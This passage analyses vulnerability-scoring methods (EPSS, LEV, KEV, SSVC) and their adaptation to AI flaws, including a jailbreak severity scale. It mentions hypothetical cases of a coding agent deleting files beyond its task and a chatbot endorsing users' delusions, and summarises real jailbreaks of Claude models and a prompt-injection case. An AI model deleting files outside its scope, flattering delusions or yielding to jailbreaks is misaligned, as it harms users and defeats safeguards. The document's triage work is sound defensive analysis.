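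"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" presents LEV as a lower bound on the probability that attackers have already exploited a CVE, because EPSS scores are too low for CVEs with past exploitation. But the LEV formula needs the probability that a CVE will be exploited each month given that it hasn't been exploited before, and EPSS scores may be too high for those CVEs. Suppose 100 CVEs each score 0.05 every month, and attackers exploit the same five each time. The scores match the exploitation rate every month, and attackers have exploited five CVEs after a year, but the LEV formula gives an expected total of 46.

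Exploitation seems to recur in this way. Of the 12,243 CVEs that saw activity in six and a half years, almost 8,000 saw it in December 2022 alone. Applied to every CVE, LEV gives an expected total of 39,925 exploited by January 2025, more than three times the number sensors had recorded by the end of 2022. Better sensors could explain some of that gap, and Mell and Spring warn that the estimates for older CVEs are less accurate. They also say that LEV's margin of error is unknown and that NIST needs industry data to measure it. For now, LEV is better for finding CVEs to re-examine than for counting the CVEs that attackers have used.

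*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) has the same problem when it converts a 30-day score into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). The formula turns 0.05 into 0.46, which is valid only if each month carries the same, independent chance of exploitation.

### Objections to exploit prediction

EPSS can predict only what sensors detect. Most of the sensors detect known attack patterns and are placed at the edge of company networks, so they often miss attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. They also can't distinguish a researcher's test from a criminal's attack. Jacobs and colleagues reply that their partners run hundreds of thousands of sensors, in organisations of all sizes, and that the data plausibly represents mass exploitation. This is a good answer for a shop or a school, but an embassy has more reason to worry about a single careful intrusion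 that no sensor detects. CERT/CC similarly warned that version 2 of EPSS applied much more narrowly than people might expect.

New CVEs are harder to score because less is known about them. For example, the SupportCandy flaw's score stayed at 0.00 for months. This problem may have grown, since 1,299 of the 1,477 features in EPSS version 3 came from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, and NIST now supplies product names for only about half of new CVEs. Those features may matter less than their number suggests, and version 5 may use other sources, but outsiders can't easily check.

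EPSS scores can also stay low after attacks begin. On 25 November 2026, CISA added a flaw in Hewlett Packard Enterprise routers to the KEV catalog and gave agencies three days to fix it. Network Incidents' *Exploited network-gear CVEs from CISA's KEV* listed its EPSS score as 1.5%. FIRST intends EPSS for vulnerabilities with no evidence of exploitation, so this case falls outside its intended use. In guidance that Mell and Spring quote, FIRST advises that evidence of exploitation "should supersede anything EPSS has to say". When the maintainers added EPSS partners' records of past attacks to the model's inputs, the model became better at identifying old exploitation but worse at predicting new exploitation. A security team should therefore check the KEV catalog first and use EPSS for flaws that aren't listed there.

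Attackers may adapt to the scores. If they know that many companies patch everything above 0.088, they have a reason to choose a CVE that scores 0.05. Someone could also inflate a score, since version 3 counted tweets without filtering out bots. Regular retraining helps against criminals who attack thousands of companies, because their new targets appear in the sensor data, but it does little against an attacker who needs only one victim.

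### Whether AI-written exploits have changed the accuracy

AI could make public exploit code a less useful signal. Attackers who can have a model write an exploit do not have to wait for someone to publish one. People can also fill code-sharing sites with AI-written exploits that nobody uses. CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks, which would leave less time for a daily forecast to be useful.

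The published figures don't isolate this effect. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security attributes the gain to better modelling and data, including better recognition of exploit code that signals a higher risk. In a press release, the company also says it trained version 5 partly to prepare for the flood of new vulnerabilities expected from Anthropic's Mythos model (Empirical Security, 2026).

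Version 3 scored 0.779 in December 2022 on what appears to be the same measure, so prediction may have become harder, though not necessarily because of AI. The versions were tested on different CVEs, probably with data from different sensors, and this kind of score tends to fall when a smaller share of CVEs is exploited. A better test of AI's effect would compare accuracy on vulnerabilities with and without AI-written exploits.

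### What a version for AI models would need

EPSS can combine data from many organisations because they all use CVE identifiers. Jailbreaks have no equally stable identity, which also makes duplicate reports hard to match. An identifier for a jailbreak would have to describe the safeguard that fails and the model versions affected, rather than a particular prompt. Developers could keep a private set of test prompts for each identifier, but analysts would still have to judge whether a new prompt belonged under an existing one.

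Records of misuse would come from usage logs. These are better in one respect than the data behind EPSS, because a developer that hosts its own model can see both the request and the answer, and so can often tell whether an attack succeeded. But each developer sees only its own users, and it may overlook misuse that its filters don't recognise, just as a sensor overlooks an unfamiliar attack.

Developers have good reasons not to pool their logs, which contain private conversations and commercially sensitive information. They could share weekly counts instead, such as how many accounts used each listed flaw and how often it worked. These counts would be enough to label each flaw as exploited or not.

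A prediction model also needs enough examples. The first version of EPSS had 16 inputs, and a common rule of thumb for that kind of model is at least ten positive cases per input, which would mean 160 flaws that attackers had used. Developers would need records of more than 11,000 flaws to find that many if attackers used 1.4% of them, the share VulnCheck found for software, or 800 if attackers used 20%.

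Those examples would also go out of date quickly. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of software exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old. A hosted model, by contrast, may be replaced within six months, which leaves at most six 30-day windows to learn from. Its successor may have different safeguards, so a forecast based on the old model could be wrong. Downloaded models stay in use for longer, but developers have no logs for them.

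### A shared list of flaws seen in real misuse

A list like the KEV catalog would be easier to build than a prediction model, because each entry needs good evidence about one flaw and no statistics. Such evidence might look like the case in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), which reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking cybercriminal known as Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted instructions on a forum for jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus models. By 21 June, he was advertising a commercial tool, built around a jailbroken Claude model, that looked for vulnerabilities in websites. He said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

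Under CISA's rules, the March post would be a proof of concept and would not qualify. The June product is much stronger evidence, although an advertisement can exaggerate and Mascellino names no victim. A list for AI flaws would therefore need to define misuse, either as an attack on a victim or more broadly as defeating a model's safeguards for a malicious purpose. The broader definition is more practical because a developer can confirm such misuse from its own logs, without waiting for someone to get hurt. Each entry could separately record whether anyone was hurt.

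The case also shows why developers would benefit from sharing the list. Trim's tool used another company's model alongside Claude, and his March post recommended several others for requests that Claude refused. A warning could have helped those companies during the 82 days between the post and the product.

CISA's requirement for a clear remedy would be harder to meet. A developer can't always patch a jailbreak, and a new filter may stop only some versions of it. The list could accept temporary measures, such as closer monitoring or suspending the accounts involved. It should also be confidential, at least at first, because a public entry could direct attackers to a method that still works. CISA already accepts evidence that it does not publish, so a trusted body could confirm exploitation in the same way.

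The workload of keeping such a list is manageable now. The KEV catalog grows by about one entry a day, and even a list of a few dozen jailbreaks would help analysts decide which reports to move forward. Getting developers to contribute would be harder, since an entry is an admission that someone has misused their product. The list would also miss a lot, as the KEV catalog does, so analysts should never assume that a flaw is safe to ignore because it isn't listed. After a few years, the entries could provide labels for a prediction model, if developers also kept records of the flaws nobody had used.

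### The evidence Reports A to D would need

Report A, in which hidden text makes a shop's support agent reveal another customer's order, is the easiest to monitor. The shop can search its logs for cases where the agent disclosed an order that didn't belong to the person asking. It can also create fake orders, which no real customer would ask about, and raise an alarm if the agent reveals one. Searching the web for pages with similar hidden text would show how many people are trying the attack. Together, these records would be similar to the data EPSS uses.

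For the jailbreak in Report B, the developer should look for the same method in unrelated accounts and check how often the model gave useful help with an attack. A single account using it might belong to the person who reported it. Fifty accounts starting to use it in the same week, or a post about it on a criminal forum, would suggest it was spreading. Investigators might also find the model's output on a victim's computer. The developer could then make a rough forecast from how fast similar jailbreaks had spread, but with few past cases it should give a range or a category instead of a precise probability.

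Reports C and D involve no attacker, so the developer needs the rate of failure in normal use instead of a probability of exploitation. For Report C, reviewers could check a random sample of long conversations, with protections for users' privacy. At a rate of 1 in 500, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 endorsed delusions. That count is consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 820 and 1 in 320, which is precise enough for triage. The developer would also need follow-up evidence, such as complaints or reports from doctors, to learn how many of those users were harmed.

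For Report D, software can compare the files a coding agent deleted with the ones its task allowed it to touch, so the developer can check every run it has records for. The developer needs that many runs because the failure is so rare. After a fix, the agent would have to complete about 60,000 runs without a wrongful deletion before the developer could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below the original 1 in 20,000.

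## Decision trees that replace a score with an action

CVSS and EPSS each give a security team a number, and the team still has to decide what to do about the vulnerability. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a number. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a vulnerability, and a decision tree assigns an action to each combination of answers, such as fixing the flaw at the next regular update or dropping other work to fix it now.

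### Why its authors rejected a single number

SSVC comes from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, where Jonathan Spring and colleagues had already criticised the CVSS formula. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues argue that "decisions are not numbers". CVSS scores can be off by half a point, so they reckon that a score of 8.9 is 60% high and 40% critical, which isn't enough to decide what to do. Some other numbers are enough, such as a temperature of 40.5°C for a parent deciding whether to take a child to hospital.

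*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), which presents the second version of SSVC, argues that numbers are more useful when there is enough data and people agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. For exploitation, the lack of data has become less of a problem since EPSS began making well-calibrated forecasts. The paper suggests that a high enough EPSS score could count as evidence of exploitation.

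Their other complaint is that CVSS makes context optional. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a small trial in which a flaw in some Medtronic insulin pumps had a CVSS score of 5.3. Under SSVC, an imaginary hospital would deal with it ahead of regular updates because a wrong dose can kill. A flaw in Sage's treasury software scored 8.8, but under SSVC it could wait for regular maintenance because there was no sign of an exploit.

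### A tree for each kind of organisation

A software company has to decide when to build a fix, and its customers have to decide when to install it. SSVC has a separate tree for each decision, and another for coordinators.

| Who decides | Questions | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, who builds the fix | Exploitation, usefulness to an attacker, technical impact, public safety | Defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle, immediate |
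| Deployer, who installs it | Exploitation, exposure to the internet, usefulness to an attacker, effect on the organisation's mission and people's safety | The same four |
| Coordinator, who may take on the report | Whether it is public and credible, whether the reporter has contacted the supplier, how many suppliers there are and whether they respond, usefulness to an attacker, public safety | Decline, track, coordinate |

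Two organisations can also use the same questions and choose different actions. Spring and colleagues advise teams to keep the definitions fixed, so that they can compare decisions, but to adapt the actions to the risk they will accept. They also warn against large trees. The first deployer tree had 225 combinations of answers for only four actions, so analysts were gathering evidence for distinctions that did not change the action. They suggest that a tree with four actions is probably too big if it has more than 60 combinations.

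Only the coordinator's tree includes a step for judging whether a report is credible. The others are for vulnerabilities that somebody has already confirmed, so analysts could not yet use them on Report E, the data theft that nobody can reproduce. CERT/CC's analysts initially presume that a report is credible, because they would rather do some extra work on a bad report than reject a good one. That policy created less extra work in 2021, before AI tools could produce convincing reports in bulk.

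### CISA's four questions

CISA (2022) adapted SSVC for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Its tree asks about:

- **Exploitation.** The answer is "active" if there is reliable evidence of real attacks, "public PoC" if a proof of concept or well-known method exists, and otherwise "none". The question is about the present, so analysts should date their answers.
- **Automatable.** The answer is "yes" if an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. One effective barrier, such as a required login, is enough for a "no", unless another common flaw lets the attacker around it.
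- **Technical impact.** This is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software or all the information on the system, and otherwise "partial".
- **Mission and well-being.** This is "high" if an organisation depends directly on the software for an essential function, or if an attack could do irreversible harm, such as causing several deaths. It is "medium" if the software only supports essential functions at two or more organisations, or if an attack could cause material harm, such as injuries. Otherwise it is "low".

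There is no "unknown" answer. An analyst who isn't sure has to make the most reasonable assumption from past events. The 36 combinations lead to four outcomes:

| Exploitation | Automatable | Partial impact: low / medium / high mission and well-being | Total impact: low / medium / high mission and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Track / Track / Track | Track / Track / Track* |
| None | Yes | Track / Track / Attend | Track / Track / Attend |
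| Public PoC | No | Track / Track / Track* | Track / Track* / Attend |
| Public PoC | Yes | Track / Track / Attend | Track / Track* / Attend |
| Active | No | Track / Track / Attend | Track / Attend / Act |
| Active | Yes | Attend / Attend / Act | Attend / Act / Act |

"Track" means fixing the vulnerability on the usual timetable and reassessing it if something changes. "Track*" has the same timetable but may call for closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the vulnerability sooner than usual. "Act", which is only for vulnerabilities under active exploitation, means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the vulnerability as soon as possible.

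CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts, shows how the tree works. The flaw lets a remote attacker run commands on a server by sending a specially written request. Suppose a state agency uses Struts for its unemployment claims website.

1. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in March 2017, so exploitation is "active".
2. The attack needs no login, and a script can send the request to one server after another, so automatable is "yes".
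3. The attacker can run any command, so technical impact is "total".
4. Paying benefits is an essential function, so mission and well-being is "high".

The outcome is "Act". Before anyone had published or used an exploit, the same agency would have reached "Attend". For a company site used only to book meeting rooms, the fourth answer would be "low", and the outcome would be "Track" before the attacks and "Attend" during them. The CVSS base score is 10.0 in every case.

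CISA also records whether a fix exists and how hard it is to apply, but this doesn't change the outcome. In CERT/CC's deployer tree, a fix can change the outcome indirectly. For example, a firewall rule that shields a server changes the answer to the question about exposure, which may lower the priority.

### Whether analysts agree, and how long they take

In CERT/CC's trial of a draft version, six analysts assessed nine vulnerabilities, first as a supplier and then as a deployer. They all had the same information and answered separately, then met to discuss their differences and could amend their answers. CERT/CC measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance.

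| What the analysts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| Exposure | 0.480 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 |
| Safety impact | 0.122 |
| Supplier's result | 0.226 |
| Deployer's result | 0.295 |

These figures make some disagreements look worse than they were, because kappa penalises neighbouring answers as much as opposite ones. The suppliers' results never differed by more than one level. But five of the six analysts had written the system, so they probably agreed more than outsiders would. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the trial but did not repeat it.

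CISA's tree has only three levels for mission and well-being, while the draft had five each for mission and safety, so analysts may find it easier to agree. But changing the mission and well-being level from "low" to "high" changes the outcome in 11 of 12 cases, while changing technical impact from "partial" to "total" does so in only 7 of 18. The question with the most influence on the outcome is therefore the kind that CERT/CC's analysts agreed on least. SSVC may be more consistent than CVSS, but a trial with six people is not enough to show it.

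The analysts also noted how long each assessment took, but CERT/CC's results don't include the times. Al Haddad and colleagues say SSVC is hard to scale when people answer the questions by hand, although the language models they tested tended to overstate the urgency.

CISA has nevertheless used it on a large scale. CISA started its public Vulnrichment dataset to help NIST during the NVD's standstill, and by 22 November 2024 the dataset held 45,621 records with SSVC answers. If CISA produced them all after the programme began that May, it averaged more than 200 a day, so the answers must be quick to produce or largely automated. The dataset covers only the first three questions. CISA leaves out mission and well-being because the answer depends on the organisation, so each user still has to make the final decision.

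### The need for context, and the problem of ties

Many organisations don't know which of their systems run a given piece of software, let alone which essential functions depend on it. Spring and colleagues accept that some of them are not ready for SSVC. They reply that organisations do most of the work once per system, so a hospital that has established what its pharmacy server does can reuse the answer for every later vulnerability in that server. They also suggest that a body such as NIST could publish default advice.

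In the meantime, they offer cautious defaults. A deployer who lacks the information should assume that the system is open to the internet, that attackers can automate the exploit, that a failure would cause major harm and that the software supports essential functions. But an organisation that used all of these defaults would get "out-of-cycle" for every vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting and "scheduled" for everything else. It could sort its queue in much the same way using the KEV catalog alone.

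Partial answers are more helpful in CISA's decision tree. If there is no known exploit and attackers can't automate an attack, the timetable is the same whatever kind of work the organisation does, so analysts don't need to investigate the fourth question.

Critics also often object that four outcomes leave too many vulnerabilities tied. Half of the combinations in CISA's tree end in "Track", and the share of real vulnerabilities that do is probably higher because attackers exploit so few. Spring and colleagues reply that a team can handle tied vulnerabilities in any order it likes. They add that the finer ranking in CVSS is an illusion, because scores are often off by 1.5 points or more, which is enough to cover the whole "medium" range.

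This is a good defence of coarse categories, although people who disagree about a vulnerability can still put it in different categories. Ties also matter less in the top category, "Act", because few vulnerabilities reach it. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August 2026, at most about 150 could qualify, and any one organisation would use only some of the affected products. A team that cannot keep up even with its urgent cases still needs a way to break ties.

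### Adapting SSVC to machine learning

In their 2020 paper on machine learning, Spring and colleagues suggested that SSVC "would be more easily adapted" to flaws in AI models than CVSS, but they didn't try it on an example. They expected most vulnerabilities in trained models to score above 9 under CVSS.

CISA's unmodified tree works badly for Report C, the chatbot that endorses delusions. The fourth question fits well, since CISA counts widespread psychological harm that requires counselling or therapy as material harm. But nobody is exploiting anything, there is no attack to automate, and the technical impact is partial at most. The outcome is therefore "Track", even if the harm were irreversible.

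A developer would therefore have to change the questions as well as the actions. The 2021 version of SSVC allows such changes only when a whole community broadly agrees on them, but CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* now encourages users to define their own questions, timeframes and roles. CVSS has no comparable option, which is the best argument for the 2020 suggestion.

### An illustrative tree for an AI developer

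The tree below is only an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and a developer would need to set its own thresholds. Its first three questions give an urgency:

| Has harm been observed? | Can it be repeated at scale without skill? | Worst credible outcome: limited | Serious | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Low | Low | Medium |
| No | Yes | Low | Medium | High |
| Yes | No | Medium | Medium | High |
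| Yes | Yes | Medium | High | High |

"Limited" harm is easy to reverse. "Serious" harm includes lasting injury to a person, including psychological injury, and losses of data, money or privacy that are hard to undo. "Extreme" harm means likely deaths or the failure of an essential service. A flaw that appears in ordinary use takes no skill to trigger, so it counts as repeatable if it happens often enough.

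The fourth question, whether the developer can mitigate the flaw now, then determines the action:

| Urgency | Mitigation available | No mitigation available |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Monitor | Monitor |
| Medium | Mitigate | Schedule |
| High | Mitigate | Restrict |

"Monitor" means keeping the report and reviewing it again if the evidence changes. "Schedule" means fixing the flaw in the next planned update, and "mitigate" means applying the available measure within days. "Restrict" means limiting or withdrawing the affected feature until a fix is ready. The tree has 24 combinations, well below the suggested limit of 60.

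| Report | Harm observed? | Repeatable at scale? | Worst credible outcome | Mitigation now? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: support agent reveals an order | No (guess) | Yes | Serious | Yes | Mitigate |
| B: jailbreak helps with cyberattacks | No (guess) | Yes | Extreme (guess) | No (guess) | Restrict |
| C: chatbot endorses delusions | Yes (guess) | Yes | Serious (guess) | No (guess) | Restrict |
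| D: coding agent deletes files | Yes (guess) | Yes (guess) | Serious | Yes | Mitigate |

The guess in Report A doesn't change the action. The shop may not know whether anyone has stolen orders this way, but it can limit the agent to the current customer's orders, and the action is "mitigate" either way.

Triaging Report D involves two guesses. The deletions may have happened only in tests, and whether 1 in 20,000 runs counts as "at scale" depends on how much people use the agent. If the developer set the threshold at ten cases a week, the agent would reach it at 200,000 runs a week. Without such a threshold, the failure rate would not affect the tree's result, just as it doesn't affect a CVSS score. But the developer can confine the agent to the folder it is working in, so the action changes only if both guesses are wrong.

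The guesses matter much more for Report B. Whether the worst credible outcome is extreme depends on how much the model's advice adds to what an attacker could already do. If the outcome is only serious, and nobody has used the jailbreak to cause harm, the action drops from "restrict" to "schedule". In Report C, the developer has evidence that the model endorsed delusions but may not know whether this hurt anyone. If the developer decides it hasn't observed harm, the action again drops from "restrict" to "schedule".

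Spring and colleagues suggest that in such cases the analyst should list every answer that is still possible instead of choosing one. Doing this for Reports B and C shows that the developer should investigate the fourth question first. If a new filter stops the jailbreak, or a change to the chatbot's instructions stops it endorsing delusions, the action is "mitigate" whatever the answers to the disputed questions. Testers could check these fixes in a few days, whereas collecting evidence about victims might take months.

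## Severity scales for jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a real jailbreak was, and one of the most capable public AI models was offline for almost three weeks as a result. An analyst has to make the same judgement about Report B.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

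Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

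*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, includes both sides' descriptions of the finding. The administration called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

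Both descriptions could be accurate, because the administration was vouching for the reporter and Anthropic was describing how many tasks the technique worked on. Neither description shows how much harm an attacker could do with the technique.

Anthropic later compared Fable 5's output with that of less capable models. Several of them, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. Lyons (2026) reported in *Feds freaked over Fable 5* that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon paper, said the technique wasn't a jailbreak.

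A jailbreak can get past a safeguard without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic says this can happen because it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin. A "minor" jailbreak gets one of these requests through, a "narrow harmful" jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

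The comparison with other models is good evidence that the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak technique poses little risk, because the technique might have found worse vulnerabilities in other software. A developer may therefore underrate a jailbreak by grading only the output it has seen, but a government can justify almost any response if it grades whatever the jailbreak might produce.

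Overrating a jailbreak also harms users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the finding, users lost access for weeks and then got a less useful model because of a jailbreak that hardly mattered.

### How Cyber Jailbreak Severity works

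On 2 July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Glasswing partners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies involved. Anthropic's reasons came from the dispute, in which developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to work on first and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It pointed to CVSS as the kind of standard that AI lacked. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that vulnerability managers reached years ago.

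An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes. The point ranges below come from *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an account of the draft by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | 0 to 4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
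| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | 0 to 2 | A single vulnerability | Several kinds of task, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware |
| Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | 0 to 2 | Extensive manual work | A single prompt |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain the technique | 0 to 2 | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

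The analyst scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the analyst adds the four scores, and the total out of 10 determines the initial level. The levels above CJS-0 are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4).

Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, whereas ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak might require a very skilled prompter yet produce something that even a professional hacker could not have written. Inaccurate output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs an expert's judgement to find those two.

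Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the last, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, and a team would be right to handle one critical report before a hundred minor ones.

An analyst may then raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

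- One output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix available in the near term.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

Despite its name, CJS measures more than severity. It also includes discoverability, which affects how likely an attack is, and the lack of a fix, which makes a jailbreak more urgent without making its consequences worse. The resulting score is closer to a priority rating, which is convenient for a triage team but could confuse a government official who reads "critical" as a measure of damage.

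The four axes also leave out whether anyone is already using the jailbreak in attacks, which is the first question in CISA's decision tree. In June, Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed such a case. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising the level is not exhaustive, so an analyst could raise it for active use, but a separate question would be more reliable.

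### Log4Shell before and after its disclosure

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component that many Java programs use. It lets a remote attacker run code on a server, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this vulnerability. 新智元 gives the levels for three versions of the story:

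| When | Who uses the jailbreak | Level |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021, before disclosure | An ordinary user, by accident | CJS-4 |
| December 2021, before disclosure | An expert tester, with elaborate prompts | CJS-2 |
| Today | Anyone | CJS-0 |

For the two versions set in 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the vulnerability, so the capability gain is large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops, even though the model has done the same thing each time. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0 because CVSS rates the vulnerability, not the help someone got in finding it.

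The drop from CJS-4 to CJS-2 is harder to explain. 新智元 attributes it to the expert's existing knowledge, which would reduce the capability gain. But under Anthropic's definitions, a need for elaborate prompts would reduce ease of weaponization and probably discoverability. Analysts who are unsure which axis a fact belongs to may count it twice or not at all.

Anthropic measures gain against existing tools because finding vulnerabilities also helps defenders. If many widely available models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic thinks it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. CNAS independently came to a similar view. The lowest end of its danger scale, published a few days before Anthropic's, includes capabilities already available elsewhere.

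The stop at zero also saves work, because an analyst needs to score only one axis to dismiss a jailbreak that works but offers attackers nothing new. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-0, an attack on a database that appears in common tutorials.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The drawback of this approach is that scores go out of date. Each time a company releases a more capable model to the public, some jailbreaks of other models give attackers less of an advantage. If a developer has 200 open jailbreak reports and such a model appears every month, keeping the scores current would take 2,400 comparisons a year. Software could run most of them, but someone would have to judge whether the outputs were equally useful to an attacker.

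The developer should therefore record the date of each score and the models it used for comparison. The rule against lowering a level can apply only within a single assessment, because otherwise a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell in 2021 would still be rated CJS-4.

It is harder to decide what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and researchers find a jailbreak for each. If analysts count the other two jailbroken models as existing tools when they score each jailbreak, all three jailbreaks score zero. Nobody then has a reason to fix them, even though fixing all three would take the capability away from attackers.

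The analysts could avoid this by counting only what other models do while their safeguards are working, but that would ignore tools that attackers have. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. If one of the weaker systems could perform the same task as a jailbroken Fable 5, the Fable 5 jailbreak would add little danger. The best compromise may be to record two scores, one against models with working safeguards and one against everything an attacker can get. A government could use the first to see what the whole industry needs to fix, and a developer could use the second to rank the reports in its own queue.

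### The trouble with adding the scores

Like CVSS, CJS does arithmetic with ordinal ratings. For example, a public prompt that works on the first attempt for many kinds of attack, but barely helps anyone, scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. A jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability, with middling scores on the other axes, also scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Both get the same initial level, wherever the boundaries between levels are, though most developers would probably want to fix the expert-level jailbreak first.

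Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests a defence of adding its scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, and multiplying is a reasonable way to combine damage per attack with the number of attacks. If each point triples the risk, for example, one more point for breadth could mean three times as many targets, and one more for capability gain could mean three times as much damage to each target.

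This works only if a point represents roughly the same multiple on every axis, which seems unlikely. Publishing a secret technique raises its discoverability score by up to two points, but it might raise the number of people who could use the technique from one to several thousand. Developers could check this against records of misuse by comparing how often attackers used secret and public techniques and what they achieved with each.

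Discoverability creates another problem. A report that a trusted person keeps secret scores zero on that axis, but the same jailbreak could score two points more if its finder published it. If a bounty paid by CJS level, a researcher who kept a jailbreak secret could earn less than one who published it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers already lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, so a payment rule that penalised secrecy would make things worse. A bounty could avoid this by basing payment on only the other three axes.

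### Levels that can only go up

The rule against lowering a level is easier to defend. A formula with four inputs will sometimes miss the most important fact about a jailbreak. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets no points for breadth, even if that vulnerability is in software that runs hospitals. The rule also stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing score.

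But it corrects only ratings that are too low. Suppose the formula rates 10 of 100 jailbreaks one level too high and another 10 one level too low. If reviewers correct eight of the underrated ones, the final list still has 10 rated too high but only two rated too low. On an exponential scale, each overrated jailbreak gets several times the attention it should. Analysts who are tired or worried about blame may also raise the level whenever they are in doubt. A developer could limit this by requiring a written reason for each increase and publishing how often its analysts raise a level.

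A developer can still lower a result early, through the capability gain score. If it decides that other tools can do the same thing, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its breadth or discoverability. Anthropic made this judgement about the Amazon technique, and 新智元 concludes that the technique would have been rated CJS-0 and that Anthropic did not need to withdraw Fable 5.

That conclusion is too confident. The government and Anthropic would still have had to agree on the score of zero, and the administration had already treated the same finding as grounds for export controls. With CJS, they would have argued about a narrower question, which others could test by giving weaker models the same task. CJS would not have settled who should run that test. 新智元 also points out that Anthropic both wrote the rules and benefits most from them.

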